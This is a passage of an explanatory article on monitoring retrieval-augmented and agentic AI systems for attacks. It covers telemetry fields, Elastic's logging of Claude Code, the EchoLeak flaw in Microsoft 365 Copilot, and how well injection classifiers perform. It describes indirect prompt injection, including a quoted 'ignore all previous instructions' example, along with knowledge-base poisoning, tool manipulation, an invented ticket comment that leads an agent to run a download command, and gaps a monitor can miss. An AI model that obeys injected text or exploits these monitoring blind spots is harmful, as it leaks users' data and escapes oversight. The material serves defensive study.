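# Runtime security monitoring of retrieval-augmented and agentic AI systems

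## What a deployed AI system does, and what can be seen of it

Runtime security monitoring means recording what a computer system does while people use it and examining the records for signs of attack. Operators of servers and networks have done this for decades. Monitoring language models is newer, and the need for it grew as developers connected the models to other software. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, but a deployed one can usually look things up in a company's documents or on the web, and often it can also send emails, change database entries or run programs. An attacker who gains influence over such a system can therefore do much more harm than causing a bad answer. Defenders can search for signs of that influence in the records of the system's lookups and actions.

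Two designs are common, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and agents. A RAG system fetches documents from a store and places them in the model's input to help it answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the method its name. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses tool calls, reads the results and continues. The two designs overlap because many agents have document search among their tools.

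### One request through a RAG system

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant for the hotel limit on a trip to Berlin. The company has cut its policy documents into passages and stored each one with an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for the question and scores the stored passages against it, usually by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It then returns the K best matches. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses K = 5. The application adds these K passages to the model's input beside the question, and the model writes its answer from this combined input.

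*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes ordinary generation as y = f(x), where the model f turns an input x into an output y. Retrieval adds outside knowledge to x and leaves f unchanged. Anyone who can write to the document store can therefore change the answers without modifying the model.

Every stage can leave a record: the query text, the identifiers and scores of the passages, the full input to the model, and the answer. If the assistant tells the employee something false about Berlin, an investigator will want to know which five passages the model received and who wrote them.

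### One request through an agent

Now the employee asks an agent to book a Berlin hotel for at most 160 euros a night and email the confirmation to her manager. The application sends the model her request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with specific arguments. In this case, it requests a hotel search with the city and maximum price filled in. Software outside the model executes each tool call. After the search, it adds the result to the input, and the application calls the model again. The second model call produces a booking request, the third a request to email her manager, and the fourth a closing message to the employee. In total, her request leads to four model calls and three tool calls.

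Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. A tool's provider may therefore be a third party that neither the user nor the application's developer knows well. In *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) treat each of these connections as a trust boundary that an attacker might exploit. They also include the agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep from one task to the next. Content that an attacker gets into memory can influence tasks long after the original interaction, so a harmful action may be recorded weeks after its cause.

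### Telemetry, traces, spans and sessions

Telemetry consists of records that a running system makes of its own activity and sends elsewhere for storage or analysis. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records, divides them into logs, metrics and traces. A log is a message with a timestamp. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace records one task as a set of linked spans, each covering one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call. The Berlin booking would produce a root span for the whole request and seven spans beneath it, four for the model calls and three for the tool calls. The links between parent and child spans show which step led to which, information that separate log lines lack.

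A session is everything an agent does for one user request or one continuous run, and is the unit that detectors usually evaluate. A session can contain several traces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a conversation identifier that an application can attach to each agent invocation to link the traces.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the fields a span can carry, and it still had the status "Development" in April 2026. Spans normally include some of these fields, but an operator has to switch on the others.

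| Step | Normally in the span | Only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | provider and model, token counts, reason the output ended, any error | system instructions, full input, full output, tool definitions |
| Retrieval | data source, number of passages requested, any error | query text, identifier and relevance score of each document |
| Tool call | tool name and description, call identifier, any error | arguments, result |

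The fields in the right-hand column are off by default because content is bulky and often private, and storing it can raise regulatory problems. This default can leave a security team without evidence of an attack. If an attacker redirected the agent's email so that the hotel confirmation went to a stranger along with a scan of the employee's passport, the default record would show the same three tools in the same order as an honest booking, with similar token counts. The recipient's address and the attachment are arguments, which are not recorded by default. Even with retrieval content enabled, the convention specifies only a document's identifier and score, so an investigator has to find the text of the passage in the recorded model input, or in an old version of the document store if one exists.

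Security advice conflicts with the default. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other services. Products resolve this conflict differently, so they export different fields.

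### Where to observe

The spans described so far come from the application, the program that assembles the model's input and handles its output. Because the application has the user's request, the retrieved passages and the resulting tool calls, it is the natural place to check whether an action fits what the user wanted. However, its coverage depends on how thoroughly developers instrument it. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often executes tools directly, and encourages developers to manually instrument any calls that the automatic instrumentation does not cover. A tool call that runs a script may also appear as a single span with a command and some output, regardless of what the script did in between.

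A tool gateway relays calls from an agent to its tools and can refuse them. One gateway can serve many agents from different developers. Deng and colleagues describe a gateway called MCPGuardian, which validates both requests and returned results in systems built on MCP. However, a gateway often has no access to the conversation that led to a call. Without that context, an email to an outside address looks the same whether the user or a web page requested it.

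Below both of these is the operating system, which handles the files a program opens, the processes it starts and the connections it makes. Monitoring software can record these events without relying on the agent, which matters when the application's own records are incomplete or an attacker has tampered with them. However, the operating system's records don't include the purpose of an event. An agent working on a software project may open thousands of files in an hour, and an analyst can't tell from the file-open events alone which files the task required.

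Network sensors record which machines exchange data, when, and how much. They can catch a large transfer to an unfamiliar server even if the sending machine has no monitoring software. Encryption usually hides the contents. The customer's sensors also miss any data that the provider of a hosted tool passes onward from its own servers, because that traffic never crosses the customer's network.

Finally, a monitor can look inside the model at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. *RevPRAG* (2024) uses them to detect poisoned documents in RAG systems. The method needs access to the model's internals while it runs, which customers who rent a model over the internet do not normally have.

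Inspecting only the final answer, which every system produces and somebody usually reads, can miss an attack. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that an attacker can disturb the agent's choice of tools while the final answer stays harmless. They drew up their list of threats with the help of a generative model and then had an expert review it, so this is an argument rather than a measurement. The Berlin case supports it, because the agent could send the passport scan to a stranger and still truthfully report that the hotel is booked.

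### Why retrieved text is dangerous

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, the retrieved passages and the results of earlier tool calls, and the model computes the next token from all of it. David C concludes that a model enforces no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

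David C compares this with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database engine never treats a value as a command. Language models have no such separation, and he thinks it quite possible that they never will. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can induce to use its privileges. Developers can make an attack harder by putting tags around outside text or training a model to give it less weight, but in his view neither measure removes the risk.

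Indirect prompt injection exploits this most directly. An attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the system, only the ability to write something it will later read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a simple example in which an employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the candidate's CV contains a line telling the model to ignore all previous instructions and declare this candidate the best fit.

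*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the problem as one of authority. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains, and a tool's provider what data it returns, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task. This definition is useful for monitoring because it does not depend on wording. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. To check authority, a monitor must determine where the text behind an action came from. This requires provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of data and its path through the system.

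The record has to preserve the text as the model received it, because a reviewer who opens the source page may not see all of that text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions. About 70% of the instances they confirmed were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. Hidden instructions do not prove malice, since some site owners in the study wanted to protect their content from AI systems or detect automated visitors.

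Knowledge-base poisoning means planting false or manipulative passages in the store from which a RAG system retrieves. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attacker who picks a question and an answer, then adds a few texts to the store so that the model gives that answer to that question. In the travel example, the planted text might state that staff must book Berlin hotels through a particular website, which the attacker runs. This passage is a false statement rather than a command to the model, so a filter that searches for commands would miss it.

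In tool manipulation, an attacker alters a tool's description or results, or steers the agent into a harmful combination of permitted calls. The provider of the hotel search could, for instance, rewrite the tool's description to say that every search must include the user's calendar. The agent would then send the calendar as an argument in an ordinary search call. Combinations are even harder to judge, because each call may be harmless on its own. An agent that reads a file and then sends an email may have leaked the file.

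### Changing the model or checking its actions

A training-time defence changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it resist attacks, for example by training it to put the user's instructions above anything that looks like an instruction in a document. A runtime safeguard is a check outside the weights that acts while the system is in use, such as a filter on retrieved text, a permission rule for tool calls or a detector that examines traces. A training-time defence is part of the model wherever it is deployed, adds no delay and can lower the share of attacks that succeed. But when it fails there is no signal, and only someone who can retrain the model can repair it. An operator can add a runtime safeguard to a rented model and change it the same day, but it adds work for the system and raises some false alarms. Deng and colleagues observe that a more robust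 model is less likely to produce an unsafe plan, but that robustness does not enforce safety at the level of tool calls. A rule that forbids email to outside addresses still applies even if the attack has taken full effect on the model.

Safeguards that judge behaviour can do so before or after an action. An inline monitor must decide before the action proceeds, so it can stop the email with the passport scan. It has to be fast, it can use only the session so far, and each of its mistakes interrupts someone's work. An after-the-fact monitor judges the records once the action or the session is over, so there is time to examine the whole sequence and pass doubtful cases to a person. By then the company can still reverse some damage, for example by cancelling a hotel booking, but it cannot recall an email that a stranger has read. Late detection may still prevent the next attack. David C expects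 that attackers will usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, and suggests that failed tool calls could reveal one early.

### How to measure a detector

Three quantities describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real attacks it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are real attacks, and it determines whether the people who read the alarms keep trusting them.

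Precision depends on the other two and on how common attacks are. Let p be the share of sessions that someone has attacked, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, pN are attacks, and the detector catches rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N sessions are harmless, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms removes N:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

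If a system handles a million sessions and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless sessions. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alarms will be real attacks. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need about 900 hours to review them all, and the detector would still have missed 100 attacks.

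Better recall hardly improves precision. Catching every attack would raise it only to about 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The share of sessions that are attacks matters just as much, so precision measured on a test set seldom carries over to real use. If half of the test sessions are attacks, the detector from the example reaches 99% precision.

Anyone who uses the formula must also decide what counts as an attack, because most injected instructions fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing such instructions. The highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. A team that counts failed attempts as attacks will report different figures for the same detector than a team that counts only attacks that cause damage.

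The web search in that study shows how the rarity of injections limits precision on real data. The team matched 3,963 typical phrases against pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and got 27,860 matches. They confirmed 12,075 of these as genuine injections, a precision of about 43%. The other matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The true precision may be slightly lower, because the team automatically accepted every match in a page's HTTP headers as genuine. The phrases wrongly flagged about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, a false-positive rate of roughly nine in a million. Precision by page was still below one half, because only 9,676 pages, or 1 in 124,000, contained a confirmed injection. The search's recall is unknown, because it would have missed pages whose injections were worded differently.

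## Elastic's records of Claude Code: what an agent's telemetry contains

A detector can analyze only the records it receives. Elastic, which sells software for storing and searching logs, uses its own products to collect such records from the AI agents on its engineers' computers. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the company's security team built the system. The post promotes Elastic's products, so it is useful for understanding how the collection works but not for judging how well it protects the company.

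The team monitors two agents from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs on the engineer's machine, where it edits files and executes shell commands. Cowork is part of the Claude desktop app and does more general office work. It can read files, run code in an isolated environment and use services such as Slack, GitHub and Google Calendar through MCP. An attacker who manipulates either agent can use whatever the engineer has connected to it.

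### Five events and their shared fields

Both agents export events, which are log messages with a fixed set of fields. Niemi lists five types.

| Event | What triggers it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | the user submits a request | the request |
| `api_request` | the agent calls the model | model, cost, token counts, response time |
| `api_error` | a model call fails | error message, status code |
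| `tool_decision` | a person or a rule allows or refuses a tool call | the decision and its source |
| `tool_result` | a tool finishes | tool name, MCP server, success or failure, duration |

Every event also carries the user's email address and an organisation identifier. Its `session.id` identifies the session, `prompt.id` links all the events that followed from one user request, and `event.sequence` gives the order of events. Filtering by `prompt.id` gives an analyst much of what a trace would provide, although the events lack a trace's parent-child links between spans. Claude Code can also export traces, but this feature is in beta and off by default.

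Anthropic notes that the email address is missing when Claude Code signs in with a direct API key or reaches the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. In those cases, the operator has to attach the user's identity separately. The event sequence number restarts with each run of the program, so a session closed and later resumed can contain the same number twice. Anyone checking the order of tool calls should sort by timestamp first.

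Claude Code's current documentation describes more than 25 event types. Several of the additions matter for security, including those logged when an MCP server connects, a plugin loads or a user changes how much the agent may do without approval.

### From the laptop to a searchable store

When a shell command finishes, Claude Code creates a `tool_result` event and attaches the identity and session fields. It sends events in batches, every five seconds by default according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. They travel over OTLP, OpenTelemetry's protocol for transmitting telemetry, to a gateway that Elastic runs on its own servers. The gateway is a collector, a program that receives, processes and forwards telemetry. It checks an access token, reads the name of the product that sent the event, and assigns the event to a data stream for Claude Code or one for Cowork. It then writes the event to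 Elasticsearch, the company's search database.

By default, Elasticsearch indexed every field in the events as a text label, so nobody could add up costs or average durations until the team declared which fields were numbers. The details of a tool call arrived as one long string containing the command or the name of the MCP server, so the team added a step that splits the string into searchable parts. Niemi says a future version will give the most valuable parts their own fields so that detection rules can use them directly.

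Elastic's published routing rule matches two product names, `claude-code` and `cowork`, but Anthropic says that sessions started from the Code tab of the desktop app use a third, `claude-code-desktop`. If a company copied the rule unchanged, events from those sessions would presumably land in a generic stream without the special processing, and a search of the two dedicated streams would miss them.

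A command has already run by the time its event is searchable, so a monitor built on this store can only detect problems after the fact. Claude Code's own permission system checks calls before they run, and `tool_decision` events record its decisions. Refusals deserve particular attention because a refused call never produces a `tool_result`. Claude Code exports the events, but the operator is responsible for looking for anomalies and raising alarms.

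### An invented session

In this invented session, a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug described in a ticket. Claude Code fetches the ticket through an MCP server that she configured. An outsider has added a comment to the ticket telling anyone who works on the bug to first run `npx login-fix`, which downloads and runs a program. The model requests that command, and the developer chooses "Yes" when Claude Code asks for permission. The table shows five of the resulting events. It omits three others, which record the first and last model calls and the permission for the ticket lookup.

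| Event | Default export | Added with prompts and tool details switched on |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | 41 characters | "Fix the login bug described in ticket 481" |
| `tool_result` | `mcp_tool`, success, 0.8 seconds, 6,140 bytes returned | server `tickets`, tool `get_ticket`, argument 481 |
| `api_request` | 1,200 new input tokens, 17,000 from cache, 95 output tokens, MCP server `custom` | MCP server `tickets` |
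| `tool_decision` | `Bash`, accepted, source `user_temporary` | `npx login-fix` |
| `tool_result` | `Bash`, success, 2.4 seconds, 38 bytes returned | `npx login-fix` |

An analyst can tell from the default export who approved the command. The source `user_temporary` means the developer chose "Yes" when asked. The analyst can also tell that it was a shell command, but not which one, because the command itself is in the right-hand column.

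Other values are harder to interpret. If the source is `config`, Claude Code decided without asking anyone. The reason could be a company policy, a rule in the developer's personal settings, a permission she gave earlier in the session or one of several others, and no field identifies which rule applied. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier can make the decision, and a separate field records its verdict. A rise in blocked calls may not indicate an attack, because a call can also be blocked when a classifier check fails partway through.

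Even a clear record of approval is weak evidence that the person considered what they were approving. `user_temporary` records only that the developer gave permission, and she may have done so without asking herself what `login-fix` was. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they approve them without inspection. They also point out that an interface may describe an operation so simply that the user can't see its risk. They do not measure how often either happens.

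Claude Code's settings determine whether an analyst can tell which MCP server the agent called. By default, it substitutes a placeholder for the names of user-configured servers, which are the ones a security team is least likely to know. But it exports the names of servers from the official registry in the `api_request` event that follows the call.

Neither column shows whether the command came from the developer or from the ticket. An analyst might suspect the ticket, because the developer's request doesn't mention `login-fix` and the agent read the ticket just before requesting the command. But the ticket could equally have been an ordinary bug report that led the model to choose the command itself. The event records only the ticket's size, so the analyst would need the text the model received to find out. The events also don't show what `login-fix` did once it was running, which only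 operating-system monitoring could record.

### Privacy against detection

Claude Code sends no telemetry to the operator's collector until someone turns on the export. Even then, it omits most content by default, though the operator can include more through several settings.

| Switch | What it adds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | the user's requests, and the model's replies unless a separate setting withholds them | replies cut at 60 KB |
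| Tool details | shell commands, names of MCP servers and tools, arguments | arguments cut at 512 characters each and about 4,000 in total, shell commands complete |
| Tool content | file contents, command output, text from MCP tools and web pages | works only with tracing, cut at 60 KB |
| Raw API bodies | the whole conversation with the model, except its extended reasoning | cut at 60 KB in the event, or complete in separate files |

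To read the ticket's text in the invented attack, an analyst would need at least the third or fourth switch turned on. These are also the most intrusive switches. A company that turns on raw API bodies copies every file the agent reads into its log store, including any passwords and customer data, which makes the store itself a target for attackers. Engineers may also object to their employer keeping everything they type to an assistant. Anthropic advises operators to turn on tool details only if they have approved their collector to hold such content.

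Without content, a detector can still use which tools the agent calls, their order and timing, and how much data they return. These signals may be enough if an attack makes the agent do something unusual, such as running shell commands in a session that otherwise only reads tickets. They help much less against an attack that changes only an argument. How much detection suffers depends on the attack and has to be measured.

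A company can record some details without recording all of them, but the settings that control this are coarse. A company that wants only the names of MCP servers must turn on tool details, which also exports commands and arguments, and then delete those at its collector. For third-party plugins, Claude Code offers a hash, a code computed from the plugin's name that is always the same for the same plugin. An analyst can use it to count how many machines load a plugin without recording the plugin's name. Hashing protects a value less well if an outsider can guess it. Claude Code withholds a similar hash of a company's security settings by default because someone could hash likely settings until one matched.

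The defaults for Cowork are less clear. Niemi says Cowork includes full details automatically, but the Cowork page of Anthropic's *Monitoring* says events contain only metadata unless an administrator turns on content capture. Anthropic may have changed the product after Niemi wrote. A security team should run a test session to check what arrives.

A study of ordinary failures suggests that traces can be hard to interpret even when they record more content. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced ten types of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted tool results and bypassed guardrails, into five multi-agent systems. They collected 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones, then asked language models to identify the type of fault from a single trace. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type 24.8% of the time. The team had shortened the traces because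 a single span could exceed 13,000 characters and a trace could contain about 100 spans, so some of the evidence the model needed may have been cut.

The model could almost never identify a bypassed guardrail, even when it could compare the trace with a normal run of the same task. In these cases, the guardrail recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked. To notice the error, a reader has to know the policy and apply it to the request again. The accepted `npx login-fix` command poses the same problem. The faults in the study were operational, so its figures do not predict how well a model would recognise attacks.

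### Sampling and other gaps

A busy system can produce more telemetry than a company wants to pay to store, so companies commonly keep only some of the traces, which is called sampling. In head sampling, the choice to keep a trace is made when it starts, usually at random. In tail sampling, the choice is made after the trace is complete and can therefore depend on its contents.

If the company in the earlier example, with 1,000 attacks among a million sessions, keeps a random 10% of the sessions, about 100 attacks will be stored. The same detector would flag 90 of these, along with 999 harmless sessions. Precision is still 8%, and analysts have only a tenth as many alarms to review, so the monitoring may seem to work as well as before. But the detector has caught only 90 of the original 1,000 attacks, an effective recall of 9%.

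Sampling leaves a less complete record of attacks that extend over several requests, because Claude Code starts a new trace for each user prompt. If a collector samples each trace independently at 10%, it has a 27% chance of keeping at least one trace from an attack spread over three prompts, but only a 0.1% chance of keeping all three. Sampling whole sessions at the same rate keeps the traces together, but still loses nine attacks in ten.

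Tail sampling helps if the selection rule keeps the traces an attack leaves. Operators who mainly want to fix faults often keep traces with errors or long delays and discard most of the rest. Every call in the invented session succeeded within a few seconds, so this rule would probably discard it. For security, a better rule might keep every session with a shell command or a call to an unfamiliar MCP server. Operators could also store the small metadata fields for all sessions and sample only the bulky content. The gateway configuration Niemi published includes a routing step but no sampling.

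Records can also go missing for reasons other than cost. If a company network restricts outbound connections and the administrator has not allowed the collector's address, Cowork silently drops its telemetry. A code repository can also contain settings for Claude Code. Anthropic says these settings cannot turn telemetry on or redirect it, but they can turn off the export of events. An attacker who controls a repository could therefore stop Claude Code from exporting events while it works there, unless the company has fixed that setting centrally or the developer's environment sets it. Because of these gaps, a security team cannot treat missing events as evidence that nobody used the agent.

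### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Elastic's pipeline uses OpenTelemetry to transport the events. OpenTelemetry also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for activities and their fields. If two products use the same names, an analyst can search the records of both with one query.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI assign each span an operation name. The monitoring company Honeycomb lists nine. Three are for different kinds of model call (`chat`, `generate_content` and `text_completion`), and three are for agents and workflows (`create_agent`, `invoke_agent` and `invoke_workflow`). The others are `execute_tool` for tool calls, `retrieval` for document searches and `embeddings` for computing embeddings. The name of a model-call span combines the operation and the model, as in "chat claude-sonnet-5".

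This vocabulary is recent and keeps changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and reorganised how chat histories are stored, version 1.39 added MCP, and retrieval got its own span only in version 1.40. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 moved all of the generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 21 August that repository still had no official release and the conventions still had the status "Development".

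Old and new names therefore coexist. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software that uses version 1.36 or earlier should keep its default output and offer the newer names as an option. A talk abstract from Observability Summit North America (2026) describes adoption as "uneven".

Claude Code, for example, uses its own event names, such as `tool_result`, and its model-call spans still use the provider field that version 1.37 of the conventions replaced. The conventions also count tokens read from a cache as input tokens, while Claude Code reports them separately. The `api_request` event in the invented session would have 1,200 input tokens by Claude Code's count and 18,200 under the conventions. An alarm for requests above 10,000 input tokens would go off if a product that follows the conventions reported this request, but not if Claude Code did.

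### The missing format for detection rules

Even with agreed names, security teams would still have to write rules for which behaviour is suspicious. For ordinary computer logs they can use Sigma, an open format for writing a detection rule once and translating it into the query languages of different products. Justin D'Souza, the chief executive of Asymptote Labs, argues that agents still lack an equivalent.

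His company makes Beacon, an open-source program that collects records from Claude Code, Cowork and competing products and converts them to one format. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* reports that the program captures full telemetry by default, unlike Claude Code, but lets users exclude prompts, command output and other content. Beacon does not monitor the operating system's kernel or processes. D'Souza told Help Net Security that controlling agents across a company would require a standard for detection rules, real-time policy enforcement and infrastructure fast enough to evaluate actions as they happen. He considers the detection-rule standard an open problem, which he attributes to the lack of a common schema for agent activity.

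D'Souza's company hopes to fill the gap he describes, but the unsettled state of the OpenTelemetry conventions supports him. A rule might flag any shell command that downloads a program soon after the agent has read text from an outside source. For Claude Code, an analyst could look for a `Bash` event with the same `prompt.id` as an earlier MCP call. Another product may use different names, which a translation table could handle, but the table couldn't supply information the product never recorded, such as the command itself or the source of an approval. A shared rule format would therefore need to specify the minimum records each rule depends on.

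### Logs that EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and allow the organisation using it to monitor its operation. For most systems, the Act does not specify which fields to log, so it leaves open whether logs must include full prompts and tool arguments.

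Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A programming assistant is not high-risk merely because it writes code. But if a company built a recruitment system on Claude Code, it could not rely on the session transcripts stored on its laptops, because Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default and the logs must normally be kept for at least six months.

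## EchoLeak: a hostile email retrieved by Microsoft 365 Copilot

The invented attack on Claude Code needed a shell command, which produced its own event. A RAG assistant can leak data just by displaying an answer, without running a command. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could include private data in its answer in a way that made the employee's software send the data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

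Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak and told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity rating as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers had nothing to install because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its side. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on published material, reports that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone using the flaw in a real attack. Aim Labs's demonstration evaded Microsoft's existing filters.

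### From the inbox to the attacker

No telemetry of a real EchoLeak attack exists, so the following account is a reconstruction. It assumes an assistant that works like Copilot and an operator who has switched on all the optional fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions. Microsoft's records may differ. In the example, an outsider sends a sales manager a hostile email. Some days later, she asks the assistant what price her company will offer for a contract called Alder.

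When the email arrives, the company's mail server records the sender, the recipient, the time and usually whether the sender's address is genuine. The text is stored in the mailbox. A monitor can infer that the message came from outside the company and perhaps that this sender has never written before. Both are also true of much harmless mail, and there is no evidence yet of whether the assistant will retrieve this message.

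**The assistant retrieves the email alongside private files.** The retrieval span contains the manager's question and the identifiers and scores of the retrieved documents, here the email and several internal files about Alder. A monitor can look up the identifiers and detect that an outsider's text and confidential data are about to enter the same model input. The same mix occurs whenever someone asks a legitimate question about a deal with another firm. A stronger sign of an attack would be an email from a stranger that keeps scoring highly for unrelated questions.

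**The model produces an answer.** The model-call span contains the full input and output. A monitor can search the output for web addresses and compare them with the private files. The Alder price appearing inside an address on an unknown server is strong evidence of a leak, but a simple text comparison would miss the price if it were encoded. The manager would probably notice little. Reddy and Gujral say the result would have looked to her like a broken link or image.

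**The manager's software makes the request to the attacker's server when it displays the answer.** This may happen after the assistant's trace has ended. Browser or network logs may show the request's time and destination, which an analyst can match to the answer. If one of the provider's own services relays the request, the logs show the provider as the destination instead of the attacker. Once the request is made, the price has left, so an inline monitor has to act on the answer before the software displays it.

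The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025) counts EchoLeak as another instance, after similar attacks on a dozen products. A monitor can try to detect the malicious text, or it can check whether all three elements are present, regardless of how the text is worded.

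### Classifiers that look for instructions

Developers build a classifier for injected instructions by training a small language model on texts labeled as containing an injection or not. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, the application flags the text and usually drops it or stops the task. In the Alder case, a classifier could check the email on arrival or just before it entered the model's input.

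*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen such classifiers. For harmless data, Liu collected the outputs of the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu then inserted attacks into the same data, and also used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with inserted instructions. The table gives the results for four of the classifiers, in percent.

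| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

The columns for harmless outputs and stopped tasks use each classifier's default threshold. For the attacks, Liu adjusted the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of harmless texts in the same test. A single flagged output stops a task, which is why PIGuard's false alarms on 30% of outputs would stop 60% of tasks.

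PIGuard leads on BIPIA but catches almost nothing on AgentDojo. Its developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and Liu concludes that a classifier works on texts whose form resembles its training data. Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style inputs, leads both agent benchmarks but misses most attacks in BIPIA, which contains the material most like the Alder email. Real attackers would probably do better than these figures suggest, because the benchmark attacks were not written to evade any particular classifier. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also found that results depended heavily on the input, with the share of attacks missed ranging from 1% to 97% across its detectors and types of text.

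The harmless outputs behind Liu's false alarms contained no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. Ordinary business mail contains many legitimate instructions, such as a request to send a signed contract to the finance department by Friday, so these false alarms do not show how classifiers would treat it.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes on harmless texts formatted like injections. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations instead of the text. Across six open models, standard probes flagged 92–98% of these harmless texts. Adding matching harmless examples to the training data cut the rate to 3–16% in applications that the probes had seen during training. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught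 a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The same examples also improved a filter that reads only text, so the choice of training data explains much of the high error rates.

Shire and Kim (2026) report less encouraging results in *PIDS-Bench* on how far better data can help. One of their detectors had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. Training on harmless examples written to resemble attacks almost eliminated false alarms on other examples written the same way, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. For the detectors they trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. They chose difficult prompts, and prompts differ from retrieved documents,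 so a company's own mail may produce fewer false alarms. The company would have to run the classifier on its mail to find out.

Even a 3% false positive rate would burden analysts. If 1 email in 10,000 contained an injection, a classifier that caught 95% of injections and flagged 3% of harmless mail would raise about 316 false alarms for each injection it caught. Dropping flagged emails automatically would spare analysts the review, but the assistant would then answer questions without some of the mail it needed.

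### Provenance labels

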